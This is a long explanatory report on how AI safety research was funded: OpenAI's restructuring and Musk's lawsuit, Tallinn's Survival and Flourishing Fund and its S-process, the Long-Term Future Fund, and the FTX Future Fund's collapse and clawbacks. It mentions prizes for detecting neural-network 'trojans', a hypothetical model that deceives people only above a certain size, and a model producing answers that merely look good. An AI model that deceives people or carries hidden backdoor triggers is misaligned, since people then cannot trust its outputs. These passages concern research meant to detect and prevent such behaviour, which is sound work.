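The nonprofit's board governed the new company, which had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

These were serious legal protections, but the company had the staff and the technology, and Microsoft supplied the computers. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that would, among other things, end the nonprofit's formal control. The board used its legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and he returned within days.

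In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and now owns a little under a quarter of it. OpenAI's lawyers valued that stake at roughly $200bn in 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The stake is worth about 1,500 times the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020, but the nonprofit had to give up its claim to all profits above the cap.

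### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, after dropping a similar case in state court. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and, according to Fortune (2026), to redirect $150bn in damages to a charitable trust. He argued mainly that his gifts had created such a trust, on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open.

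OpenAI answered that Musk had given general support without conditions. Its tax returns and audited accounts recorded no restricted donations. It also argued that Musk had no right to sue, because he had given up control of the money when he paid it to YC.org and the donor-advised funds. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that giving through an intermediary did not prevent Musk from suing, and that a trial would decide whether he had attached any conditions.

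Musk could have avoided much of this uncertainty with a written agreement. He had set terms for his 2015 donation to the Future of Life Institute, which fixed an amount for each year. With OpenAI, he had to rely on emails, conversations and the organisation's founding documents to show what he and the other founders had agreed.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding who was right about the conditions. It found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the remaining claim against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal. The judge warned that an appeal might be difficult, because when Musk learned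 of OpenAI's conduct was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Aaj News' *Musk loses legal battle against OpenAI*.

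## Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, let other people recommend where much of his money should go. From late 2019 to the end of 2022, changing panels of assessors recommended about $45m of grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn supplied 92 per cent of the money, and roughly half of the total went to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, often to individuals new to alignment research. Researchers could apply to either fund if Open Philanthropy turned them down, but some of the money and people behind the three funders were the same.

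### Tallinn's money and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Tallinn sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts his net worth at about $900m, compared with more than $12bn for Dustin Moskovitz. He gave to MIRI for years and helped found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He has also invested in AI companies, including Anthropic.

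Tallinn donated some of his money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that hired staff for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at that centre, co-founded BERI. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), BERI used about $2m of Tallinn's donations to start the fund in 2019, and Critch set it up with Tallinn's support. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly collects and assesses applications, and donors then decide whether to pay for what it recommends.

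The money from BERI ran out after three rounds of grants. From 2021 Tallinn provided nearly all the money, with small contributions from Jed McCaleb, the cryptocurrency founder who had given to MIRI, and from the Casey and Family Foundation. Between 2020 and 2022, SFF's assessors recommended about $2.2m for BERI itself, most of it to help university groups in Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Berkeley.

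Tallinn published a commitment for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. He tied it to the price of ether, presumably because he owned a lot of cryptocurrency. For 2024, he promised 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, which was $2,100, so he owed $42m. He gave $51m, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). This formula commits more to charities in years when ether's price stays high, but even a brief drop can shrink the commitment. If ether had fallen to $1,000 for an hour, Tallinn would have owed only $20m.

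### How the S-process works

SFF chooses grants using the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". Critch and Tallinn developed it with Oliver Habryka, Kevin Arlin and Jason Moggridge, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

The funders first agree on a group of "recommenders" to read the applications. The current rules allow four to twelve, and each round up to 2022 had five or six. In the second round of 2021, Tallinn looked for people with varied views, mixed new and returning recommenders, and made part of the final choice at random.

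Each recommender then estimates how much good each applicant would do with another dollar. They enter the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would do no further good, and the shape of the curve between those points. They meet several times to debate the applications and can change their numbers until the last meeting. The software shows where they disagree most.

The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much they trust each one with more money. The program then hands out the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step, a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant they think would use it best, given what each applicant has already received from all the recommenders. The funders can see how the grants would change if they trusted a recommender more or less. They can also adjust the results, and they make the final decision.

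Suppose a funder has $120,000 and gives two recommenders, Ana and Ben, $60,000 each. A theory group could use up to $50,000 and a training course up to $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values the first dollar to each applicant. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the applicant has the most it could use.

| Recommender | First dollar to the theory group | First dollar to the training course |
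|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 |

At first, Ana gives only to the theory group and Ben gives only to the course. When each applicant has about $37,500, Ana values another dollar to either at about 2.5, so she starts dividing her money between them while Ben continues to fund the course. The theory group ends up with $45,000 and the course with $75,000, and Ana then values another dollar to either at 1.

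Ben thought the theory group was worthless, but it still got most of what it could use. If the funder trusts Ben more and gives him $90,000 and Ana $30,000, Ana spends her whole share on the theory group and Ben spends his on the course.

SFF deliberately favours applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable. This suits research in which experts disagree about what will work, for the same reasons as Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving. It also leads the group to spend more than any one member would alone. In late 2021, any of the six recommenders would have returned a substantial part of the money if given sole control of it, but together they spent almost all of it because each found different things worth funding.

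The method also rewards applicants for asking for more. If the theory group persuades Ana that it could use $100,000, the value of each additional dollar to the group falls more slowly, and its grant rises from $45,000 to $60,000 even if Ana's opinion of its research stays the same. Recommenders can correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but applicants still benefit from proposing a larger budget.

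A recommender who strongly objected to a grant had little power to stop it. In some Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rounds, including the one in the second half of 2020, any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the funder could still pay it (*SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). In the first half of 2020, the recommenders had voted unanimously to drop this veto (*SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2020). By 2022, SFF simply put an asterisk beside any grant that a recommender wanted to disown. It used only one that year, beside a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

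A full round takes months, so in January 2022 Tallinn began to let selected people make faster "speculation grants". In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) announced that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute to charities. SFF deducts a speculation grant from whatever the main process later recommends, but the charity keeps the full amount even if the recommendation is smaller. The Foresight Institute, for instance, kept the $80,000 it had already received when the recommenders settled on $15,000.

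### Where Tallinn's money went

The totals below cover the grants in SFF's announcements, from the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) to the *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). They leave out the extra money, less than $0.2m in total, from speculation grants that exceeded the recommendation.

| Year | All grants | From Tallinn | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
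| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0m | $1.1m | $0.9m |
| 2020 | $5.4m | $3.6m | $1.8m |
| 2021 | $19.4m | $18.4m | $1.0m |
| 2022 | $18.1m | $18.1m | none |

SFF does not publish an AI total for these years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts about $53m for AI safety since 2019, including $30m in 2023. If that count ends with 2023, about $23m came before 2023, or 51 per cent of the $44.9m in the table. The share was similar among grants in the second half of 2022, when organisations that clearly worked on AI risk received about 40 per cent of the money, or 50 per cent including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong.

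The rest went to an unusually varied group. The largest recipient in the first round was an institute for research on ageing, and a meditation project received $100,000. Later rounds supported new voting systems, charter cities and plans to feed people after a global disaster. In late 2022 Pronatalist.org, which wants people to have more children, received $482,000, nearly as much as the alignment charity FAR AI received. A committee that had to reach consensus would probably have funded fewer of these.

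The main recipients connected with AI safety, from 2019 to 2022, were:

| Recipient | Total |
|---|---|
| LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure | $3.4m |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, with Critch's work and BERI's support | $2.3m |
| Alignment Research Center | $2.2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2.1m |
| Redwood Research | $1.3m |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1.2m |
| AI Impacts | $1.0m |
| David Krueger's group at Cambridge | $1.0m |
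| MIRI | $0.9m |
| Ought | $0.8m |

Open Philanthropy also funded several of these organisations, so SFF often served as a second donor rather than finding researchers nobody else would fund. Nearly all the grants were for general support.

McAleese puts SFF's median AI safety grant at $100,000 and its mean at $274,000. Even its smaller grants normally went to existing charities. People without an institution had to find a charity to receive the money for them or apply to a sister organization, according to the fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022). Someone who wanted to spend six months learning to do alignment research had a better chance of getting money from the Long-Term Future Fund.

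### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began making grants in 2017. It is one of four funds under EA Funds, which lets donors give to a cause and leave the choice of recipients to a small group of managers. The fund's managers were volunteers in its early years. According to McAleese, it has spent about $20m in total, about half of it on AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers voted independently on applications, then discussed them until they agreed. The fund had closed applications for its first round of 2019 when it received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. It reopened them for two weeks and awarded $875,150 to 21 applicants, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019).

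EA Funds reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.2m in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. The fund accepted 37 per cent of all applications and half of those it considered in detail, which means that its managers rejected about a quarter of all applications without a full review.

Such small sums can buy a lot of a young researcher's time. In 2021 Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research, so that he could move into the field from theoretical computer science. Alexander Turner received $30,000 to work on a mathematical account of side effects, the damage an AI system might do because nobody told it to avoid it. Both are in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), along with $85,000 for AI Safety Camp, where beginners tried out research. (The fund sometimes paid for more. The same round included $250,000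 for one student's doctorate.)

In July 2022 the fund gave Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, $30,103 for nine months of safety research alongside the degree. Hobbhahn then founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, according to the fund's page *Marius Hobbhahn*. Apollo received $882,000 from SFF in 2023.

Not every grantee founded an organisation, and a fund is likely to publicise its best results. Hobbhahn was already publishing good work and might have succeeded without the money. But his grant was small enough that the fund could afford many failures. SFF's 2022 grant to Redwood would have paid for 42 grants of that size.

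Open Philanthropy sometimes paid for career changes itself, but it was short of staff. Supporting the Long-Term Future Fund let it leave applications for small grants to the fund's managers.

Fund managers commonly offered new grantees about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry, which could be well above an academic salary. This made the field attractive to capable programmers, but the grants also relied on a few managers' judgment of people with little published work.

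### Conflicts of interest

The people qualified to judge alignment projects often ran some of their own. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, was a recommender in all five SFF rounds from late 2019 to late 2021. He led LessWrong and then Lightcone, which received $2.4m in those rounds. He was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, to which SFF's recommenders awarded $2.1m in 2021.

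Habryka was not the only recommender with ties to a grantee. In early 2021 Katja Grace was a recommender while AI Impacts, the research group she founded, received $303,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Critch's research at Berkeley received $898,000 in the same round. Critch had been a recommender in the first two rounds but was not named as one in this round. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, received $510,000 in 2020.

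Under SFF's rules in late 2021, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation, but could not give it money or join the discussion about it. So the grants to Lightcone that year do not show that Habryka awarded money to himself.

The rule was much less effective against favours between colleagues. Habryka could not fund LessWrong and Grace could not fund AI Impacts, but each could fund the other's organisation. There is no evidence that they traded support, and they may have admired each other's work. But the S-process needs only one enthusiastic recommender to fund an organisation, so excluding one recommender does little if the others are that person's friends or allies.

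Outsiders could not check most of this. Two of the six recommenders were anonymous in early 2021, and three were in late 2021. SFF announced the size of each grant but not the reasons for it, although recommenders could publish their own reasons.

The Long-Term Future Fund was more open about its reasons. In 2019 the manager who most wanted to make a grant usually wrote the public explanation, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). These explanations were detailed, but they came from the person least likely to mention weaknesses in the argument. The managers recorded their votes in a shared spreadsheet, and anyone who had or suspected a conflict of interest added a note beside the application. Later grantees could ask to be left out of the public reports, and 52 of them, with grants totalling $1.4m, did so between January 2022 and April 2023.

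### How independent the funds were

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no formal connection with effective altruism, but its money often went to the movement's organisations. In late 2021, about $4.8m of its $9.6m went through charities with "effective altruism" in their names, according to the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (SFF, 2021). That included $1.4m for the Long-Term Future Fund and $0.7m for its sister fund for effective altruism projects.

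The Long-Term Future Fund was less independent of Open Philanthropy. About 40 per cent of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, 50 per cent from direct donations and the rest from other institutions. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy. An alignment researcher whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could get a second opinion from the fund's managers, but not a fully independent one.

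In 2023 Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund tried to separate, which gave the fund's managers more freedom to make their own decisions but less money to spend. Bergal stepped down as chair, and Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants with a two-for-one matching offer. To get the full $3.5m, the fund had to raise $1.75m elsewhere. That September it was still about $450,000 a month short for the next six months, or $2.7m in total.

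Competition for Tallinn's money also increased. In late 2021 SFF's recommenders struggled to spend their budget, but by April 2025 Tallinn was calling the fund "ridiculously contested" and trying to get applicants to raise money more widely.

Moskovitz then joined Tallinn as a funder. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its main 2026 round came to $63.6m, more than twice the top of its estimate. The round included $3.0m from Moskovitz for Lightcone. Coefficient Giving still made its own grants, but in this round Tallinn and Moskovitz relied on the same assessors.

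## The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. By August 2022 it had awarded about $32m for AI safety, probably more than any other funder that year except Open Philanthropy. It also encouraged people in the field to plan as if money would no longer be scarce. Nearly all of the fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried and three of his colleagues. When FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, some researchers lost grants they were counting on, and others had to decide whether to give back money they had already received.

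### Bankman-Fried and his colleagues

Bankman-Fried studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked as a trader, and founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that he often told journalists he had gone into finance only because of "earning to give". This is the idea, popular among effective altruists, that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the income. He was close to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement. His wealth peaked at an estimated $22bn to $26bn, which on paper made him a much richer donor than Dustin Moskovitz.

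The Future Fund was the part of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation that dealt with humanity's long-term prospects. Its launch announcement listed three other major donors: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who were senior engineers at FTX. All four donors' wealth depended on those two companies. Ellison, Wang and Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions of dollars in FTX customer deposits, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

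### Three ways to give money away quickly

The fund opened at the end of February 2022. It planned to give at least $100m that year and said it could give up to $1bn, across subjects including AI, pandemics and economic growth. $1bn was more than three times what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety over eight years.

Nick Beckstead ran the fund. He had overseen much of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks before moving to the FTX Foundation in November 2021, according to *Nick Beckstead* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. His team at launch was MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Avital Balwit joined by June. Five people could not study hundreds of millions of dollars in projects in any depth, so they experimented with ways of getting others to find and choose the grants.

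Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported the results of the first four months. The amounts are rounded.

| Method | All grants and investments | AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, worth $31m | 60, worth $11m |
| Open call | 69, worth $27m | 15, worth $5m |
| Chosen by staff | 25, worth $73m | 1, worth $5m |
| Total | 262, worth $132m | 76, worth $20m |

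More than 1,700 people applied during the three-week open call, and the fund accepted 4 per cent of them. The staff had hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs who were new to these subjects, but most of the promising applicants already worked on them or belonged to the effective altruism movement. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation, so the response was weak evidence of how many outsiders were interested. In alignment, the staff singled out Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, as someone they might not otherwise have considered.

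The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a project, the staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They spent less than half as much time per dollar on these grants as on the open call. The staff had not known about most of the projects, but thought they would have been happy to fund about 80 per cent of them, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion special weight.

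One enthusiast was enough to get a project funded, as in Jaan Tallinn's S-process, but a regrantor did not have to debate the choice with anyone first. The fund paid regrantors partly for the quality of their grants and partly for the amount they gave away, which gave them a reason to spend.

The fund kept the regrantors' names private, so a researcher who didn't know a regrantor had no obvious way to approach one. Several readers of the June update thought it was sensible to withhold the names, because a public list would attract flattery and applications designed to please a particular person. One of them also warned of nepotism and asked how the fund would find people outside its networks now that the open call had closed.

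The staff themselves chose where more than half of the money went. The largest amounts they gave were $15m to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and about $14m to the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill had co-founded the centre, and both he and Beckstead were advisers to Longview. Only one of the staff's 25 choices was an AI project, so regrantors had much more influence over the fund's AI safety spending than over its spending as a whole.

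### What alignment researchers were promised

AI made up about 15 per cent of the fund's total by mid-June. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the $32m estimate cited above for February to August, and *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* estimates the fund's AI safety money at $30m. Both estimates count awards rather than payments.

The largest known recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers. It received $6.5m between May and September 2022, according to a 2023 court filing by FTX's new managers.

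Ought, a nonprofit research group, won $5m to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The project was connected to alignment because Ought was interested in supervising an AI system's process instead of only its results. A person who can't tell whether a long answer is correct may still be able to check each step. Rewarding sound steps also gives the system less incentive to produce an answer that only looks good. The award accounted for nearly half of what regrantors had given to AI by June.

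Levine's $1.5m would also support students and collaborators. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, received $1.25m. AI Impacts was to get up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The fund also offered $50,000 in prizes for detecting "trojans", hidden flaws that make a neural network change its behaviour when given a particular input.

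The fund did not pay all the money it promised. It had awarded $160m across all its subjects by 1 September. After the collapse, Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cited a person familiar with the fund who said that about $90m of its promises would never be paid. This suggests that recipients got about $70m, or less than half. The estimate is rough because the $90m may include promises made after 1 September. The fund's public list also included at least one award that the recipient had turned down.

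### When money seemed plentiful

On its application form, the fund asked how much money a project could productively use each year "at maximum scale". The staff particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The upper end of that range was more than the whole AI safety field received in a year.

Some applicants responded by asking for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars immediately. The staff had meant to attract organisations that would start small and grow if they were successful, but they found few of these.

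Many effective altruists had come to believe that capable people were now scarcer than money, so the fund paid for people to train or change careers. By June it had made more than 30 such grants, worth between $1,450 and $175,000 each. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for a salary and computing. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. The largest grant went to a recent law graduate, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity. The fund approved it within 24 hours because Leach had an offer from a law firm and had to answer soon.

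Regrantors had spent about a third of their $100m by mid-June. The main trial had begun in April and was due to last six months, so they were only slightly behind schedule, and their pace was little evidence that good projects were hard to find.

If people were the scarce resource, it made sense to pay them generously and decide quickly. This approach also meant that researchers were leaving other jobs, and founders were hiring staff, with funding that depended on one company's continued success. A professor with a university salary could cope with losing a grant more easily than someone who had just changed careers.

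### The warnings

Public warnings about relying on one donor were rare and mild. In filings with the British charity regulator, the Centre for Effective Altruism listed "loss of major donors" as a significant risk. Its remedy was better systems and financial forecasting, which would help it anticipate a shortfall but not replace the money.

The movement had trouble with another cryptocurrency donor before FTX. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Ben Delo, who had been due to pay part of MIRI's 2020 grant, with failing to guard against money laundering. His share was about $1.5m, small enough for other funders to replace.

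Some organisations were wary of Bankman-Fried's money. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5m after checking the offer. MITRE, an American research organisation, declined $485,000 for work on biological weapons and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. Neither said exactly why. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine commented under the launch announcement that state tax law required the university to confirm the foundation's charitable status, but it could not do so.

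Ridge Barker, a lawyer who advises charities, told Bloomberg News that nobody should expect nonprofits to have discovered the fraud, since large investors with far more resources had missed it. This is a good defence for missing a crime but a poor one for relying so heavily on one fortune. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply by the summer of 2022, and even an honest exchange could have lost most of its value.

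### November 2022

On 2 November CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Many customers began to withdraw their money, and by 8 November FTX had stopped paying them. Binance, a rival exchange, agreed to buy FTX that day and backed out the next.

*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the Future Fund's staff had resigned on Thursday 10 November. Some reports date the resignations to 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. The staff wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund, and that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. MacAskill wrote that he did not know which was stronger, his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried or his "self-hatred" for believing him.

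Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge the month before FTX collapsed. The fund had promised him $158,000 for fees and living costs but had not paid any of it. He told Howcroft (2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*) that he didn't realise at first that the news about FTX affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't find any and left on 1 February.

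At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000, and university projects had won more than $13m in total. Howcroft's figures come from the fund's announcements, so they include money the recipients never received.

Other donors offered help within days. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, announced emergency funding on 13 November, according to EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*. On 16 November Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. They could apply if they had never received their money, or had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It promised to consider these requests but did not commit to replacing every grant.

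At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. It expected to raise its standards because much less money was now available for the same projects. Moskovitz's fortune had also shrunk during 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, by Holden Karnofsky, made exceptions for urgent requests, existing commitments and money that important grantees needed to avoid costly disruption. Researchers with good but less urgent ideas would have to wait, even if they had never dealt with FTX.

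### When a bankrupt donor can take money back

After a company goes bankrupt, the people managing what is left (the "estate") can sue to recover some of the payments it made beforehand. The money goes to its creditors, who in this case were mostly FTX's customers. American law gives the estate two main ways to recover payments, and grantees mainly feared the 90-day rule.

The 90-day rule stops a failing company from favouring some creditors over others. Suppose it owes money to ten suppliers, pays one in full and goes bankrupt a month later. The estate can usually recover that payment and share it among all ten, even if the supplier did nothing wrong. For FTX, the period began on 13 August 2022. But the rule covers the payment of existing debts, so it applies more clearly to a grant that FTX was legally bound to pay than to a simple gift.

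The law on fraudulent transfers covers payments made at least as far back as two years before a bankruptcy filing, and four years under many state laws. It applies to payments a company makes to cheat its creditors, but also to some honest ones. If the company was already insolvent and got much less in return than it paid, the estate can recover the difference. A donor gets nothing of financial value in return for a gift, so the whole gift may be at risk. Federal law protects many charitable donations by individuals from such claims, but not donations by companies.

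A charity that received $100,000 from FTX in April 2022 and another $50,000 in September could therefore lose all $150,000, although only the September payment fell within the 90 days. If the April payment was made honestly, the estate could recover it only by showing that FTX was already insolvent then. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so none of its grants was old enough to be safe. McAleese left grants made after 1 August out of the $32m, reasoning that many of them had to be returned. The cutoff is a reasonable way to exclude money researchers couldn't keep, but some earlier grants may also have had to be returned.

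1Day Sooner, a health charity, received a $25,000 grant in May from North Dimension, a company that Alameda had used to collect FTX customers' deposits. Because North Dimension was part of the bankruptcy, the estate could more easily argue that the money belonged to creditors.

In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month, and warned that they might sue those who refused. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen Future Fund grantees who had each received between $100,000 and $2m. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April, and many planned to wait.

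### What the grantees gave back

ARC decided soon after the collapse to return its $1.25m. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC explains that it had come to believe the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, after deducting legal and administrative costs.

ARC acknowledged that this decision was unusually easy because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy awarded it exactly $1.25m in November 2022, possibly as a replacement.

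The Future Fund had given Lightcone Infrastructure at least $2m. By November 2022, Lightcone had spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts, including for a building renovation, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. It later asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy refused.

In October 2023 FTX's managers sought documents about the $6.5m and told the bankruptcy court that the Center for AI Safety had rejected their requests for information, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The filing did not seek to recover the money.

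Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Long-Term Future Fund, paid the estate $26,786,503 that December, the largest known settlement among the movement's charities. This was everything it had received from FTX in 2022, including money from well before the last 90 days. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* says the payment came from FTX's own money or from donors who had agreed to it, so donors to the Long-Term Future Fund did not unknowingly pay for it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also returned all its FTX money.

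Some charities settled for less than they had received. GiveWell had received $1.5m of FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and had already passed it on to programmes for the poor. The estate proposed that the two charities each repay half, minus their costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, so the programmes did not have to return anything. A small research group would rarely have had that much to spare.

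### How the claims ended

FTX and its related companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70m from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*. Molly, who worked on Open Philanthropy's legal team, wrote it as a summary of an independent investigation for the court. The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing.

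According to the Future Fund's own figures, 119 of its first 262 grants and investments were for less than $50,000. Together they came to about $2m, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Many people with grants of that size still received letters demanding repayment and had to consider paying a lawyer to answer them.

The estate had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, to sue grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained that a demand letter did not extend this deadline. Grantees who had not been sued, and had not signed an agreement giving the estate more time, were probably safe. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that other countries' deadlines might be longer, and planned to wait six years to be certain. Another grantee, whose grant was probably too small for the estate to pursue, gave all of it to charity.

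In October 2024 a court approved a plan to pay 98 per cent of FTX's creditors about 119 per cent of what they were owed, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Creditors Will Earn 119% Profit in Bankruptcy Settlement*. The estate could afford this partly because some of Bankman-Fried's investments, including a stake in Anthropic, had risen in value. But the plan valued claims at cryptocurrency prices from the day of the bankruptcy. A customer with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of about $17,000 and would get back roughly $20,000, although a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by then.

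## Anthropic: donors who became shareholders, 2021–2022

Anthropic raised $704m in its first two investment rounds, in 2021 and 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500m of it. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main donors to alignment research, also bought shares. The $704m was about three times what grantmakers awarded for all of AI safety in those two years, but probably only a small part of it paid for alignment research.

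### Why the founders started a company

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, who became chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who became president. Members of the team had helped build GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and had worked on "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as its developers spend more on training it.

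Those laws help explain why the founders wanted so much money. At OpenAI in 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05th power of the computing used to train it. Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent, and a further 11 per cent reduction requires ten times as much again. Anyone who wanted to study the most capable models therefore had to expect rapidly rising bills.

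When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, understand and rely on. Dario Amodei said the goal was to make research advances that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and then to deploy those systems in ways that benefit people. When it announced its second round, Anthropic added that it had studied sudden changes in what language models can do as they grow, and had concluded that researchers needed to study safety problems "at scale". If a model starts to deceive people only above a certain size, for example, experiments on smaller models will miss the problem.

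The founders had seen OpenAI give up on paying for large models with donations. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124m, almost as much as OpenAI had received from donors in five years. As a company, Anthropic could also offer its staff shares, which helped it compete with Google and OpenAI for researchers.

The case for large models is stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others. Anthropic developed ways to make a chatbot "helpful and harmless", and testing them properly requires a fairly capable chatbot. But a nonprofit could have paid for the work behind much of Anthropic's early progress in interpretability, which, by the company's own account, came from working out how small language models behave.

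### The objection that it sped up the race

Another company building advanced models gives its rivals a reason to move faster. It also has to sell products to repay its investors, and better models make better products. Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, which led Anthropic's $450m round in May 2023, told Forbes that the investment was a leap of faith, "but this was the team that built GPT-3". Razavi was investing in people who had shown they could make AI more capable. Tallinn has said that he welcomed a company focused on safety, but that starting one was also a form of proliferation.

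Anthropic replies that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, so it is better if some of the leading developers care about safety. It argues that these developers can test safety methods on the best models, show competitors that the methods work, and influence regulation.

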